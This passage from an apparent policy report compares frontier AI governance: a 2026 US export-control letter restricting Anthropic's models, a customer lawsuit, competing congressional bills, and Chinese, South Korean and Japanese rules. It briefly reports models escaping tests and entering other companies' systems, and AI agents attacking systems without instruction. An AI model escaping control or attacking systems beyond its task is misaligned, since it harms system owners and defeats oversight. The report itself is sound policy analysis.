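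Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, doubt that the letter was within these powers. One reason is that a model may not be a controlled item at all. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any item for which Mythos or Fable was required. A January 2025 rule extended controls to model weights, which can be copied as a file, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. Before the letter, Commerce had not treated a model itself as controlled technology.

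It is also unclear whether remote access counts as an export. When a customer in Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, the model's weights stay in the United States. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions are still on its website, and companies have relied on them for years. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give Commerce the power to control remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters do not think the department already has it.

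Officials can reply that a restriction that left out remote access would miss the danger. A foreign intelligence service could use the model to find flaws in an American power company's software without having a copy of the weights. This is a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that the present law covers remote access.

The letter's worldwide scope is the hardest part to defend. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern about foreign military intelligence, but they know of no precedent for such a broad requirement. Officials might argue that a Chinese agent could easily open an account through a company in Canada, but that would more easily justify strict checks on foreign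 customers than a ban on all of them.

Section 4817 also raises a procedural doubt. It allows Commerce to impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a licence, but only on technology that officials have identified through a process that includes public comment. That process is poorly suited to a letter responding to a newly reported weakness.

The order did not contradict Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier. The executive order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing applied only to its section on frontier models and did not affect export law. The result was still confusing for developers, because the government had just offered them a voluntary scheme and could apparently impose a licensing requirement by letter.

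### The Legion lawsuit

A customer challenged the order before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion asked the court to set the order aside, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and planned to seek a temporary block while the case continued.

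The startup's founder, Arthur Rothrock, was worried about the precedent, asking in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop officials from doing the same to OpenAI or any other developer. Anthropic did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Legion would have struggled to win in court even if it had read the regulations correctly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. Legion would probably have had to show that Commerce had acted wholly outside its authority or violated the Constitution.

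The court never decided the case because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The government can therefore send a similar letter with no ruling standing against it, and the next company to receive one will face the same uncertainty. Short orders are hard to challenge because they may end before a judge reaches the main question.

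### When a capability should trigger a control

Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding which models to restrict. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials restrict a model if it lets an adversary do materially more than existing tools allow. Under a capability-based approach, they restrict a model if it has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

The incremental approach applies the concept of uplift to export control. Anthropic relied on it when it argued that rival models could do the same things as Fable 5. If they could, restricting Fable 5 alone greatly harmed American customers while denying attackers very little. But to make that judgement, officials need to get detailed knowledge of every comparable model quickly. If they wait for proof, they may act too late, because they cannot take a capability back once it has spread.

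A capability test is easier to run, but nearly every frontier model can do something that an official could call sensitive. As more models acquired an ability, officials would also have to restrict more products, even though each restriction would protect the public less.

Hoefer points out that CAISI already measures these capabilities, but the government has not published a standard that links its findings to restrictions. Commerce could publish one through ordinary rulemaking. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a temporary export category for newly controlled technology, in which the department could publish the technical features it is concerned about. Developers would then know before a launch whether they were likely to need a licence.

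A published standard would still leave a gap for models whose weights anyone can download. Reddie notes that such models have so far not been subject to export restrictions, because nobody can contain them after publication. So this power works best against a company that already controls access to its model and could switch it off.

### The main proposals in Congress

The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated a third proposal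 with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's draft | Senate negotiations (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, with further duties based on revenue and AI spending | Very large models, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Models with the most advanced capabilities |
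| Who examines the developer | Independent auditors, and government-licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Government auditors could test products |
| Who could stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| State law | One national standard for transparency, audits and reporting | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Blocks state laws on certain severe risks |

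Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the size limits for Anthropic's draft come from the policy framework the company based it on.

The FRONTIER Act takes much of its language from the state laws, including the thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also cover a model that helps a person develop or release a cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. New York and Illinois count a cyber attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the federal bill would cover much more cyber misuse. Companies would also have to treat any theft of model weights, or any loss of control over a model, as a critical incident, even if nobody was hurt. The bill applies to general-purpose models, so it would not cover a model trained only on genetic sequences.

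The bill defines a large developer as one that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Such a developer would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that it had. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these plans, so companies would find it harder to satisfy the law with a vague plan than they do in New York.

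Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment by a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's plan was good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the company followed it. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved not safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict even with clients they want to keep.

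Under the bill's strange definition of "safe enough", a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier would have to weigh new medicines and higher productivity against a small chance of a pandemic, and a profitable enough model might pass despite a risk that most people would reject. The EU's code of practice lets companies choose their own limit, but it does not require anyone to weigh deaths against economic benefits.

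The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Since developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability, officials may well need to lower it. As the bill is written, they would have to ask Congress to do so.

Anthropic's draft also requires testing, safety plans, public reports and whistleblower protection. Its shorter list of dangers that could justify stopping a model covers biological weapons, cyber attacks and a model that escapes its developer's control, but not chemical or nuclear weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

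### Who could stop a model, and how quickly

The proposals differ most in how they would handle an emergency. An example would be an outside evaluator finding that a model already on sale can coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus, though nobody is known to be trying.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model without asking a judge first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that the order could cover development and internal use as well as sales. The bill defines such a risk as "present or impending". The government would probably argue that the model's ability to help is enough, because the next user might be dangerous, while the company would argue that a risk is not imminent unless there is a plot.

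Anthropic's draft bill would give the evaluator 72 hours after finishing its assessment to notify the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that officials could not shut down the model on their own, even if they concluded it posed such a risk. The draft would also bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model.

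Judges can act within hours when they have to, but a judge in this case would need evidence about virology, some of it perhaps classified, and the model could stay on sale in the meantime. The delay would matter even more if a model had escaped and was breaking into computers.

Anthropic has good reasons to want a judge involved. In the June case, officials shut down its products with a letter that gave no factual explanation. The company was already fighting the government in court over its placement on a supply-chain blacklist, which came after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A secretary who can stop a model without a judge might use that power against a company for reasons unrelated to weapons.

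Senate negotiators discussed letting the government block a release and letting the company challenge that decision in court, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Congress could combine these ideas by letting the secretary act at once but having the order expire after a few days unless a judge approves it. The government could then respond to a fast attack, and a company would not lose its product for 18 days if the government's case were weak.

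### Liability, starting dates and state law

The Senate proposal includes a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask a company to prove that it was doing so. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the negotiators had not published a text by 14 September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

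Two narrower bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. A company like Hugging Face could use such a law after a break-in. Neither bill would obviously help the victims of a biological attack, because a person would carry out the attack even if a model helped.

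The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, argues that liability for severe harm is essential if breaching the other duties is to have consequences. It adds that the framework included liability only as a principle and gave courts no standard to apply. Making developers pay for every misuse would be a simple rule to apply but might bankrupt a careful company, while a rule based on reasonable care would lead to long disputes about what reasonable developers do.

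Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act quickly, companies would not need a safety plan or an audit until at least a year after it became law. The July text gives Commerce 180 days to write its main rules. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due in late August and the plans in March 2028 at the earliest. Illinois will require both a plan and an audit two months before that.

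The July text would create a single national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's statement, published by Capitol Releases, presented this as protection against a patchwork of state rules. The bill came from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that proposal the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

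Trahan has since been rewriting the bill so that federal law would replace only less strict state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Losing him would make it harder to attract other Republicans, many of whom want a national standard mainly because it would replace state laws.

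In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Its own draft would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, so the two positions are consistent only if the draft is strong enough to replace those rules.

### Should developers need permission first?

An emergency power lets the government stop a model after finding a problem, while licensing would require the developer to justify the model's release in advance. In 2025 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill close to licensing, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers above a computing threshold would have to let the Energy Department test their models before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the national nuclear weapons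 laboratories, so it has experts who can judge secret information about warheads. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

Supporters of licensing cite the scale of the possible harm. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for an accident afterwards, and that nobody could meaningfully compensate the victims of a global pandemic. It therefore calls for licences, independent tests before release and legal authority to halt dangerous work.

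Others want binding standards without necessarily requiring a licence for each model. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a letter asking Senate leaders for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies should not write their own rules. Their proposal would leave release decisions to developers but give officials a fixed standard to enforce.

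The practical objection is that licensing depends on the people who decide on applications. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test before release works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. An understaffed office would either delay harmless products or approve dangerous ones to clear the queue. The institute also observes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. A medicines regulator handles far more applicants.

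Delay can harm safety as well as profit, at least in cybersecurity, where the June shutdown took the models away from both defenders and attackers.

Licensing could also protect the companies that already dominate the market, because they can pay for lawyers and withstand long waits. Requiring licences only for the most expensive models would limit this problem. Political favouritism is harder to prevent. The government would need published criteria, written reasons for its decisions and quick appeals, none of which Anthropic had in June.

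CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, before lawmakers converged on published safety plans. Since this summer's break-ins, some members of Congress have wanted to go beyond licensing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

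Senator Mark Warner has proposed a SAFE AI Act that would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models, and would ban software meant to bypass safety controls. The ban would need an exception for honest researchers, who have to try to bypass a filter to test whether it works. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate bill with the same name.

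The case for requiring permission before release is strongest for models that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons, because an emergency order may come after someone has already used the model. For most other models, mandatory testing and a power to stop a release would probably provide much of the same protection with less delay.

### The chances of a federal law

The midterm elections in November gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that the current Congress does not pass before it ends will lapse, so Trahan would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

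A House majority can pass a bill by itself. In the Senate, 60 senators must normally agree to hold a vote, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill. He said in September that existing laws gave the government adequate tools, which Reuters took to mean that he would not sign new rules for AI.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Even with all the Democrats Lau and colleagues counted, supporters would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

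Those numbers are high but not absurd. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and Beyer, Nathaniel Moran and George Whitesides have started a cross-party AI safety caucus with more than two dozen House members. Cruz told reporters that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Some in the industry also want a law. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus* reports that OpenAI wrote to congressional offices on 9 September asking them to "act now".

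But these groups want different things. Companies generally favour one national rule that replaces state laws, while many Democrats refuse to give up the protections in California, New York and Illinois. Democrats are also divided among themselves, and several of their committee leaders have resisted a proposed select committee on AI because it would take the subject away from them.

Supporters could attach AI rules to a large bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence bill, which both parties are already trying to use to restrict chip exports. He might also accept a modest law based on the audits and internal controls in the White House Accord. A general licensing requirement is much less likely to become law while he remains in office. Until Congress passes something else, a president who wants to stop a model quickly will probably use export law again.

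## China, South Korea and Japan: state supervision, statute and guidance

President Trump's officials had to stretch export law to take a model off the market in June 2026. Chinese officials can stop a model more easily, but no binding Chinese rule seems to require a developer to check whether its model could help with a weapon or break into computers. South Korea has a safety duty in statute, but the threshold is so high that the government thought no model met it when the law took effect. Japan's law calls for companies to cooperate but sets no fines.

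China still had no single national AI law in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Its rules are spread over several documents, only some of which bind companies:

| Document | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes | Security assessment and filing for public AI services, mostly about content |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Yes | Bans hacking and supplying hacking tools; has a new clause on AI |
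| Biosecurity Law (2021) | Yes | Bans biological weapons and helping others to get them; controls risky research |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) | No | Lists risks, including weapons knowledge (2.0) and autonomous cyber attacks (3.0) |
| Industry safety commitments (December 2024) | No | Companies promise to test their models |

### What China's binding rules require

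The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures with six other agencies. They require any company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public. The company tests its own model or pays someone else to, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office along with its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials can test the model before they pass the file to Beijing. Companies normally wait for the CAC to accept the filing before they launch, so the procedure works much like a licence.

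The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the tests in a 2024 technical document that became the basis for a national standard in force since November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those drawn. The risks on the committee's list are mostly political, legal and commercial, such as inciting subversion, discriminating against a group or infringing copyright. A question about making a bomb could come up under terrorism.

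OpenAI's tests allow for the possibility that a model may know the answer to a question it refuses, but the Chinese test counts a refusal in the model's favour. A model that refuses 290 of the 300 questions passes, even if it could teach virology very well to anyone who got around its refusals. The 2024 document asked developers to pay attention to models that could write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for those abilities.

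The Measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory that uses a model only internally therefore has nothing to file, and one that publishes a model's weights without running a service may also be exempt.

China's Cybersecurity Law bans people from supplying programs made specially for breaking into networks, and from giving technical help to someone they know is attacking one. Like older hacking offences elsewhere, it hardly applies to developers of general-purpose models. The January 2026 amendment raised the maximum fine for the worst security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). It also added a clause committing the state to support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, concludes that the clause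 introduced no new legal requirements.

China's Biosecurity Law bans biological weapons, as well as inciting, funding or assisting others to develop or acquire them. It sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires scientists to get approval or register before doing the riskier kinds. A prosecutor could try to argue that a developer "assisted" a customer who made a pathogen, but the law doesn't require anyone to examine a model beforehand. The law was written for laboratories, and a person can ask a chatbot for help at home before entering one.

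Two Chinese accounts support the conclusion that no capability test is compulsory. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, has explained that the country's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. According to the summary of her account in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a CAC official, Wang Zhiwei, acknowledged an urgent need for routine professional tests of contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These tests would concern a model's defences more than what it could do without them.

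Regulators may still ask for more than the published rules require. Under the Measures, a company must cooperate with inspections and explain its training data and algorithms, and an official worried about pathogens could presumably ask about them during the filing. But no public standard governs such requests, and outsiders can't know how often officials make them.

### Weapons knowledge in the safety frameworks

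The non-binding documents address weapons much more directly. TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, stated that developers must not train models on sensitive data from fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). This instruction had no legal force, and it was hard to follow because ordinary chemistry and biology textbooks contain some of the knowledge that a weapon maker needs.

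Framework 2.0, from September 2025, was more realistic and warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb dual-use knowledge in training. According to China Daily, the framework explains that developers train models on broad data that may include the basics of these weapons.

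If the knowledge is already in the model, someone has to measure how useful it would be to an attacker and then restrict access to it, but the framework requires neither step. China also seems to have had no equivalent of the British or American testing institutes at the time. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025 and, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), presented it as a counterpart to those institutes. But the Carnegie Endowment found in June 2025 that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

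Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about their safety work. The promises resemble those American companies made to the White House in 2023. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had also signed the stronger Seoul commitments in May 2024.

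### What changed in China in 2026

Officials spoke about these dangers far more openly in 2026. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the CAC, warned that advanced models' ability to find software flaws had overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. She also mentioned models that had escaped from tests and entered other companies' systems. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she also said AI had lowered the barriers to entry in biology and genetics. She warned that this increased the risk of research ethics violations, which somewhat understates the danger of someone making a virus.

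Two weeks later TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), drafted under the CAC's guidance. Its section on cyber attacks warns that people with little skill can launch complex attacks by typing instructions in plain language, that defences built on fixed rules may stop working, and that an AI agent pursuing a legitimate task may attack another system without being instructed to. The framework also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards of an open-source model, and that the developer then cannot repair every copy. China's leading developers mostly publish their weights. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), citing research by MIT and Hugging Face, reports that Chinese open models had 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American models.

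Framework 3.0 is still guidance. In OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentator explains how such a document can gradually gain force, as the committee turns it into national standards, industries turn those into detailed rules, and companies apply them. The filing test developed roughly this way. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institution has extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If the CAC made that benchmark part of the filing, China would almost immediately have a compulsory test for frontier risks.

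The Chinese government can write binding rules quickly when it considers a subject urgent. In December 2025 it published draft rules on AI companions, which simulate friendship or romance. It issued the final version in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July, about seven months after the draft. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the final text as softer on companies than the draft but stricter about children. When these rules took effect, Chinese developers still had no binding rules on measuring how much their models could help someone with a pathogen.

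In China, export control may come closest to a binding rule on powerful models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of restricted and prohibited exports. The rules for large models would require a licence to export the weights and the developer's private technical knowledge. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the rules would cover a model if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on one of several measures. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, but four had passed the parameter threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that would cover only models trained on "important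 data", meaning data that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked.

The Commerce Ministry said one reason for the draft was the danger that non-state actors could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. Much of the draft, however, seems aimed more at protecting trade secrets. One of the top-ten measures is safety performance, so a company might need a licence because its model was unusually safe. The draft also exempts open-source technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. It is therefore most lenient towards the models that are hardest to keep from attackers. ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

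On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced that it would speed up work on an AI law. Wang Ruomeng, a commission official, promised safety standards covering the whole life of a model, transition periods, and sandboxes in which companies can experiment under lighter rules. The news site ifeng presents the plan as one of the most comprehensive in the world. Wang also said developers should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Until China passes the law, no rule specifically requires developers to disclose dangerous test results.

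### Why a promise means something different in China

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the only consequence was some lost trust. A Chinese company that broke a safety commitment could not be as confident of avoiding further consequences, although its commitment is no more legally binding than Anthropic's was.

One reason is that the companies made their promises through an industry alliance whose secretariat is a research academy under the industry ministry. The same government accepts their filings, awards public contracts and can summon their managers for a talk. If officials think a service is dangerous, they can order it offline for some other breach, because the content and data rules are so broad that most companies have probably broken one. The ministries can also act quickly. Under their October announcement, exporters had to start registering the listed technologies the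 same day, while the list was still a draft. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions.

Moving abroad may not free a company from this supervision either. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI-agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese government reviewed the deal on security grounds, and the companies had to undo it. An American official seeking the same result would have had to cite a statute and expect a lawsuit.

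This makes Chinese companies' promises partly binding, but the government decides when to enforce them. It could hold a company to a promise the company wants to drop, or release it from one if, for instance, testing for biological risk were delaying a model that the state wanted for industry or the army. No member of the public could ask a court to enforce the promise, so a promise to the public is hard to tell apart from a promise to the state in such a system.

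The power also protects people only if officials use it against these dangers. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese regulators remain focused mainly on information security and content, and the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance rather than as research worth doing for its own sake. Such companies would probably start measuring biological uplift very quickly if the CAC asked them to, but they have little reason to do it before then. Several people the Asia Society spoke to blamed American chip controls, which leave the laboratories with less computing power for testing. The controls may be part of the explanation, but testing a model with written questions about virology takes very little computing power.

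Some developers may already be going further than the rules require. Concordia AI reported in September that GLM-5.3 had a staged release. In August it reported that its own risk indices for frontier models had risen severalfold (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*). A report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the CAC, proposed that countries jointly restrict the use of AI in sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report also suggested emergency procedures for halting experiments and withdrawing models. These proposals are meant for other governments as well as China's, and they could influence the coming law.

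### South Korea's safety duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Act's safety duty for frontier models a world first. The European Union's duties had begun in August 2025, but South Korea was the first single country to impose one.

Article 32 requires a company whose AI system passes the computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The company must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This is closer to the European approach than to New York's, because the company has to reduce the risk and not only follow a plan it wrote. The article names no weapons. A developer would have to treat the system's help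 with a pathogen as one of the risks, but the Act does not specify how to measure that help or how much is too much.

The Act has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as medical care, hiring, loans and the running of nuclear facilities. Those rules deal with mistakes an AI system makes in a power station. Only Article 32 could apply to a chatbot that explains how to build a warhead.

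South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The ministry's draft safety notice adds risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, so a model that meets the threshold may still not be subject to the duty. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no model in the world met the standard, and the government still believed this when the law took effect, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

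The claim was doubtful even then if it referred only to computing. Epoch AI, an American research group, had estimated in 2025 that xAI used more than 10^26 operations to train Grok 3. It is even less likely that all the leading American models of late 2026 fall below the threshold, but most developers don't publish their training totals, and the ministry has not named any model it considers covered. The largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold, so Article 32 does not apply to the open models that anyone in South Korea can download and alter.

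The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has deferred all fines until 22 January 2027. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* lists the grounds for a fine, which include failing to appoint a Korean representative, refusing an inspection and ignoring an order to correct a problem, but not failing to assess a risk. A developer that skipped its biological tests would therefore be fined only if the ministry found out and ordered it to do them, and it then refused.

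The ministry's orders matter more than its fines, because a large developer would mind losing the South Korean market far more than paying $20,000. Even during the grace period, the ministry can inspect a company, demand data and suspend a service that threatens safety. But it has said that it will investigate during this period only in exceptional cases, such as a death. That policy makes sense for mislabelled images but much less for weapons, because the duty there is meant to prevent any deaths.

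IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the ministry deliberately used the decree to apply the law to as few companies as possible. But the ministry rejected industry calls to suspend the obligations and delayed only the fines, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). Because the threshold is in a decree, the government can lower it without asking the legislature to amend the Act. The legal duty may not yet apply to anyone, but the government could make it apply within months if a model frightened its officials.

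### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The Act is mainly meant to get people to use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* traces it to worries about low adoption and investment, and to the government's ambition to make Japan the most "AI-friendly" country in the world. Legislators deliberately left out strict rules and penalties.

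Under Article 6 of Japan's AI law, in the Japanese Law Translation version, universities and research institutes are to "endeavor to cooperate" with the government's measures. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate as well. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) describes the business responsibilities as non-binding because there is no penalty for breaking them. No court or official can therefore enforce the statutory duty against a company that declines, so in practice it works like a voluntary commitment, except that it applies without the company signing anything.

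Under Article 16 of the Act, the government can study cases in which someone used AI for an improper purpose and violated people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice. If a criminal used a Japanese model to break into a hospital's computers, officials could investigate how it happened and recommend better safeguards to the developer, but they could not use the Act to order the developer to add them.

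The Act created a headquarters chaired by the prime minister, which produced Japan's first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. The plan relies on public investment of 1 trillion yen (about $6.3 billion) over five years, according to Law.asia. It treats security as part of making AI trustworthy and calls for strengthening the Japan AI Safety Institute, which publishes guides to testing and red-teaming. In one guide, the institute asks developers to check whether a model gives out information useful for terrorism or crime. The plan directs ministries and cannot add duties that the Act lacks, so it does not require developers to test for biological or cyber risk.

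Japan's clearest statement on these weapons is the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which it negotiated as chair in 2023. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that the country's AI Promotion Act requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. The government can therefore use those guidelines to ask Japanese companies for the CBRN and cyber tests in the code.

The practical case for this restraint is that Japan benefits from testing done by foreign companies without paying for a regulator. These companies build most of the frontier models that people use in Japan, and the larger ones already test for these dangers because of European law or their own policies. But Japan would have no law of its own to apply if a Japanese developer built a dangerous model and sold it only at home, or if a foreign company gave Japanese customers a version with fewer safeguards.

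### India, Singapore, Canada and Australia

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing law instead of a new AI statute, and assign research and testing to the country's AI Safety Institute. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents, which recommends limiting what an agent can access and keeping people accountable for the agent. The framework is more relevant to cyber attacks than to biological weapons.

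Canada's government proposed an AI law in 2022, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. By then the government had set up an AI safety institute with C$50 million over five years, mainly for research. Australia considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI but left them out of its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relies on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

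## Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons: controls on materials and secrets

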